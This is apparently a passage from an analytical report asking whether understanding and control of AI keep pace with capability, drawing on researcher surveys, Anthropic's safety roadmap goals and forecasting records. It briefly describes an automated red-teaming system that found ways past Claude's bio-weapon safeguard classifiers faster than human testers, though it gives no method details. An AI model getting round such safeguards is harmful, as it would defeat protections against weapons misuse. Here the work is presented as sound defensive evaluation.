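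### What researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen of them raised "adaptation lag", the fear that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One interviewee suggested that a major milestone would be when "we can't understand how the model works at all".

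The interviewers asked about the risks of AI that automates AI research, and later counted how many people mentioned the risk that understanding falls behind. The 17 who did were mostly discussing the future, and the other eight may have agreed without bringing it up, so the count doesn't show how many of the 25 think understanding has already fallen behind.

The sample was also far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who accepted came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have counted them the same way. That matters because the paper gives different counts for the same question. In the summary, 17 of 25 people expected companies to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. In the main text, half of the 20 people with a clear answer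 expected this, while six gave more qualified answers. Krueger also sits on the panel for the AI Safety Index, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

The interviewees had personal stakes. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Company researchers said that seeing rapid progress first-hand had convinced them, but sceptics thought companies had a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics faced the opposite pressure. One interviewee warned that talking about runaway AI progress could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot".

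They were split on red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, is easy to check but may not match the danger as well as a limit on "autonomous self-improvement", which is hard to measure. Some also worried that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. The difficulty of setting measurable limits also affects any rule that ties capability to understanding, because it needs a checkable standard for both.

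*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in October 2025 but collected its answers two years earlier, from 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. The respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but they could believe that without thinking the research was falling behind.

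Wording also had a large effect on the survey's results. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The typical forecast was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Answers to a single question about whether safety research is "keeping up" could depend just as much on how it is worded.

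When asked open questions, AI researchers mostly raised concerns that were more immediate and social than human extinction, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The survey team read thousands of written answers and sorted them by hand, and it acknowledges that its own judgement shaped the categories. The survey provides little evidence about the pace of interpretability, but it is a useful check on surveys that ask only about catastrophe.

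Surveys of specialists have the opposite weakness, because they draw on small groups who already care about the subject. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of safety research for importance and tractability, each out of 5, and multiplied the two averages. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involved better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. But few experts rated each area. One area scored 20.19 with only four people rating it. If one of them had rated its importance one point lower, it would have scored 19.13 and dropped below monitoring of AI agents, which scored 19.70 from nine people.

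Respondents may also have read the same arguments just before answering. After the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a commenter objected that the event's organisers had recommended memos about people using AI to seize power. The organisers agreed that some attendees had read the memos before taking the survey, but doubted that the memos had strongly influenced them.

Some judgements appear in joint statements instead of surveys. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the speed of AI development. The signatories work close to the technology, and their request could go against their employers' commercial interests. But a list of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed. The *International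 AI Safety Report 2026* judges that risk management is improving but insufficient.

More AI incidents don't always mean less understanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that critical research on managing AI's risks remains to be done, but it doesn't claim that science is the main bottleneck. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but market incentives weren't enough to make companies act.

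### Goals with deadlines

A specific goal announced in advance is easier to check than an opinion. Amodei's April 2025 goal, that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, has a date but doesn't include a test for whether it has been met. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026, or the end of it.

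"Most" is harder to check, because nobody can calculate the share of problems detected without knowing how many were missed. Planting flaws in a model, as in the auditing exercises, would make the total known. If one team planted 20 different flaws and another found 11, the second team would have found most of them, but that would hardly count as reliable detection. Anthropic would also have to specify how many false alarms it would accept.

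Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which began in February 2026, is more specific. It gives deadlines and logs every change, and *Previous goals* keeps the original wording. The table covers the goals Anthropic had closed by 19 October.

| Goal | First deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on policies for keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as complete on 2 April |
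| List what a highly secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed by the deadline |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Logged as complete on 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
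| Automated search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

The last goal is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and it wanted an internal method that matched or exceeded their collective ability. It compared an automated system with these outsiders on eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other, and it took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months.

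This is progress in evaluation, but the reported comparison is narrower than the original goal, which also covered chemical weapons. Beating the best individual submission also doesn't show that it beat the participants' combined findings. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial overall, which was the test it had set, but hadn't yet published the full results.

The constitution goal had more to do with understanding models. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company planned to check Claude against it partly with interpretability, which it wanted to provide a "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". By October, all of Anthropic's recent system cards included interpretability evidence, but the company's update gave no measure of how much it added. Anthropic also conceded that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively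 than intended. This testing was one of the parts of its audits that didn't need interpretability, and Anthropic had expressed high confidence in those parts.

Anthropic sets these goals, decides whether it has met them and can retire them. The log doesn't describe any goal as missed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the goals are "public goals", not commitments. Readers can still use the log to spot a moved deadline or a looser definition, which is more than most companies offer.

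The experts behind the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the finding as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

The roadmap also dates both sides of the comparison, which is unusual. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. Two are due on 1 January 2027: automated investigation of attacks, and comprehensive records of its AI development that AI systems can search for problems. But its broad programme of security improvements isn't due until 1 July. If AI reached that level in January and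 Anthropic finished the programme on time, security would lag by six months.

### Forecasting records

Forecasters have a track record on AI capability but none on understanding of AI. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of capability predictions and found that most people had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

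Todd also graded his own forecasts and found them too slow. He has a stake in the result, because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype. The review also covers a period when progress probably sped up, which would make earlier forecasts look too cautious even if they were reasonable at the time.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, where models reached 40.7%, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where models reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and models reached 82%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated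 public attention to AI.

These errors matter for safety planning. Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability in 24 months and schedules 20 months of work on detecting it. If the ability arrives after 15 months, the detection work will finish five months after it was needed, even if the researchers keep to their schedule.

There appears to be no comparable scored record for interpretability or for safety research in general. The AI Futures Project's questions for 2026 cover benchmarks, revenue, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a safety category, but the open forecast in that category is whether an AI-led cyberattack will steal a closed model's complete weights. Grading that forecast in 2027 will provide some evidence about security but very little about whether people understand the models.

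Forecasts about capability are easier to score than forecasts about understanding because benchmarks produce a number on a known date. Forecasts about understanding could be scored the same way if someone specified the test in advance. For example, forecasters could predict how many of 20 planted flaws an outside team would find in a leading model by December 2027, with set limits on hours and false alarms. Repeating the test each year would also show whether progress in interpretability surprises people as often as progress in capability has.
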